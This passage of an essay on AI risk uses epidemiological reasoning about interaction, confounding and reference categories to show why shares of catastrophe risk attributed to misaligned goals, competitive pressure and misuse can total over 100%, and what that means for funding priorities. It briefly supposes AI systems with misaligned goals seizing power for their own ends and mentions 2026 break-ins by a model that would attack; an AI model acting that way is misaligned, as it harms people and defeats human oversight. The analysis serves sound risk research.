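The difference can be much larger. Suppose pressure does harm only by producing misaligned goals, much as a bad diet can cause strokes by raising blood pressure. The risk of harm is 10% with misaligned goals and 1% without them, whether or not there is pressure. There is a 50% chance of pressure, and the chance of misaligned goals is 50% with pressure and 10% without it. The total risk is then 3.7%. Ending pressure would lower it to 1.9%, so pressure's share is 49%. Ending misaligned goals would lower it to 1%, so their share is 73%. These shares total 122%, even though pressure doesn't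 make misaligned goals more dangerous. If we held misaligned goals fixed, pressure's share would be zero.

Knowing that two sources tend to occur together would not tell us which of these calculations to use. *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, a forum post, points out that if one event makes another more probable, the second also makes the first more probable. Pressure and misaligned goals could occur together because pressure produces misaligned goals, or because rapid technical progress produces both. A reply to the post suggests that a cause is something we imagine manipulating. That seems right, so we have to ask what would change if someone reduced the pressure.

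Even the direction of an effect can be unclear. For example, poppinfresh thinks tension between great powers could prevent cooperation and speed up the development of dangerous weapons. But it could also speed up the development of defences, or lead countries to adopt more varied policies, so that they don't all make the same mistake. The model leaves these effects out because they are too uncertain.

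### What would the world be like without the source?

"Never smoked" is a fairly clear alternative to smoking, but "no misaligned goals" could mean that an AI system's goals are exactly what its developers intended, or only close enough to do little damage. Suppose the alternative is a milder form of misalignment, with a catastrophe probability of 2% by itself and 8% combined with pressure. The total risk would fall from 5.2% to 2.8%, so the share due to the more serious misalignment would be 46% instead of 69%.

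"No competition" is even vaguer. It could mean that only one company builds advanced AI, that several build it under an agreement, or that companies compete on price but not on safety. A single company would have no rivals to race, but it might have a dangerous amount of power. The share of the risk due to competitive pressure would be different for each alternative.

Medicine has this problem too. Pearce and Greenland criticize a definition of independent action because it depends on the choice of reference category, and note that there may be no correct choice for characteristics such as gender or ethnicity. Similarly, we could describe competition as a cause of risk or cooperation as a protection against it. The forum entry *Existential risk factor* calls a protective factor an "existential security factor". In the interview, Ord suggests better education as a possible example.

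Ord's own reference level, a century with no great power war, is clearer than most, but it can still be read in several ways. In the interview, he imagines pressing a button that prevents such a war. In the book, as *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* quotes it, he asks how much of the risk would disappear "if you knew that the great powers would not go to war". Learning that there would be no war would also be evidence that governments would be sensible about other things, including AI, so it could lower our estimate of the total risk by more than preventing the war would. Attributing the whole reduction to the absence of war would ignore confounding, the same mistake as blaming matches for lung cancer.

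In a later essay, Ord makes this distinction for climate change. Cutting emissions lowers the risk, while discovering that the temperature is less sensitive to emissions than scientists feared lowers only our estimate of it.

It also matters whether the button removes only the war or the fear of war as well. Ord expects more cooperation and fewer weapons to be built, which suggests that he means both. If leaders still feared a war that could no longer happen, they would probably go on building weapons. The 1% to 2% risk by 2100 that poppinfresh attributes to great power war leaves out the effects of tension without war. The post points out that this figure closely matches Ord's one in 60, but the match is less reassuring than it looks because the two estimates don't cover the same effects.

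### Can the shares help set priorities?

A foundation can't divide its budget according to shares that total 133%, giving 69% to work on misaligned goals and 63% to work on competitive pressure. But even if the shares totalled 100%, they would be a poor guide to the budget, because the foundation needs to know how much risk its money would remove, given what others are already doing.

Suppose a grant could lower either the probability of misaligned goals by 1%, from 0.3 to 0.297, or the probability of competitive pressure by 2%, from 0.6 to 0.588. Misaligned goals account for 3.6 percentage points of the total risk, so the 1% reduction would remove 0.036 points. Competitive pressure accounts for 3.3 points, so the 2% reduction would remove 0.066 points. The grant would therefore reduce the total risk more if it were spent on competitive pressure, even though pressure has the smaller share.

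The effect of a grant depends on what other groups do. If they were about to halve the probability of competitive pressure, the grant for work on misaligned goals would remove only 0.0225 points instead of 0.036, because misaligned goals would coincide with competitive pressure less often.

The overlap between the shares matters much less for small projects than for large ones. This table shows the reduction in total risk, in percentage points, from cutting the probability of each source by the same proportion.

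| Cut in each probability | Pressure only | Misaligned goals only | Sum of the two | Both cuts together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 1.65 | 1.80 | 3.45 | 2.78 |
| 100% | 3.30 | 3.60 | 6.90 | 4.20 |

A foundation that makes small grants can add up their benefits with little error, but a government that planned to eliminate both sources of risk would overestimate the total benefit by more than half if it added up the benefits of eliminating each one alone.

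Ord also treats the size of a risk as only one consideration when choosing what to work on. In the interview, he starts with importance, tractability and neglectedness, which are roughly how much risk there is, how easy it is to reduce and how few resources already go towards it. He then considers the particular opportunity, since some are a hundred times better than others. He worries that the idea of risk factors could lead people to relabel whatever they already cared about as work on existential risk. Almost everything affects a very broad factor, so one person's contribution to it may be tiny.

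*The Precipice* says that if several risks are equally tractable, or we have no idea which is more tractable, the world should ideally spend on each in proportion to its contribution to the total risk. *A critique of The Precipice* traces this rule to a conjecture by the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt and reports finding no proof of it. It also questions whether the risks are equally tractable, because scientists understand biological threats much better than they understand how to align advanced AI.

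This rule also has difficulty with overlapping sources. Suppose that competitive pressure arises only when companies are rivals and regulation is weak, and that neither condition adds to the risk in any other way. Removing either one would end the pressure, so each has a share of 63%. If the foundation listed the two conditions separately, the part of the budget for competitive pressure would rise from 48% to 65%, even though the danger was the same.

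Some measures can be assessed without knowing what share of the risk is due to each source. The critique favours spending on resilience, such as food supplies that would help people survive and recover from almost any disaster. If this lowered all four probabilities of catastrophe in the AI example by a tenth, the total risk would fall by a tenth, whatever those shares were.

### Are the sources of AI risk mostly separate?

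Nobody has shown that sources of AI risk interact as smoking and asbestos do, which is another objection to the comparison. The break-ins of 2026 seem to have required both a misconfigured test and a model that would attack, but they were small incidents, and a catastrophe might happen differently. Such an interaction would also be hard to prove. Even in epidemiology, as Pearce and Greenland acknowledge, samples of the usual size are often too small to detect a departure from the additive pattern.

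But the residual argument needs evidence too. Without a reason to think the overlap is small, we can't conclude from the 69% for misaligned goals that pressure accounts for at most 31%.

There may be good reasons to think so for some pairs of sources. A person who uses AI to design a deadly virus needs a system that follows instructions, while a system that seizes power for its own ends does not need a human criminal. Suppose misaligned goals would cause a catastrophe with a probability of 10% and misuse with a probability of 5%, independently of each other, and nothing else could cause one. The total risk is 14.5%, slightly less than the sum, because there is a 0.5% chance that both would happen. The risk would be 5% without misaligned goals and 10% without misuse. The shares are therefore 66% and 31%, which add up to 97%, so the residual argument would lead to almost no error here.

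Ord gives a more general reason in the interview, when discussing fears that two disasters might strike together. If each has a probability of one in 100 and they are independent, the chance of both is only one in 10,000, so even a strong interaction adds little to the total risk. In the AI example, if competitive pressure and misaligned goals each had a probability of 5%, they would coincide in only one world in 400. The interaction excess would make up 3% of the total risk instead of 52%, although the combination would be just as dangerous.

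This is a strong argument for rare events, but competitive pressure is not obviously rare. Its probability in the example is 60%, and many people would say it is already here. A common condition can add a good deal to the risk even if its effect is modest. Ord himself suggests that the ordinary strain of dealing with climate change might raise the biggest risks, such as those from AI and engineered pandemics, by about a tenth. He puts these two at roughly 10% and 3%, so a tenth of their total would be more than a percentage point. He calls this a sketch and says researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk think climate change matters much more. Cremer and Kemp (2024) go further and criticize one approach to existential risk for its "simplistic, threat-based models of risk assessment".

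Whether the shares add up to nearly 100% depends largely on which sources of risk are on the list. Misuse and misaligned goals may be mostly separate and yet both depend on competitive pressure. If 60% of the catastrophes in the example with misuse would not have happened without that pressure, then its share is 60%. The shares for misuse and misaligned goals still total 97%, but adding pressure brings the total to 157%.
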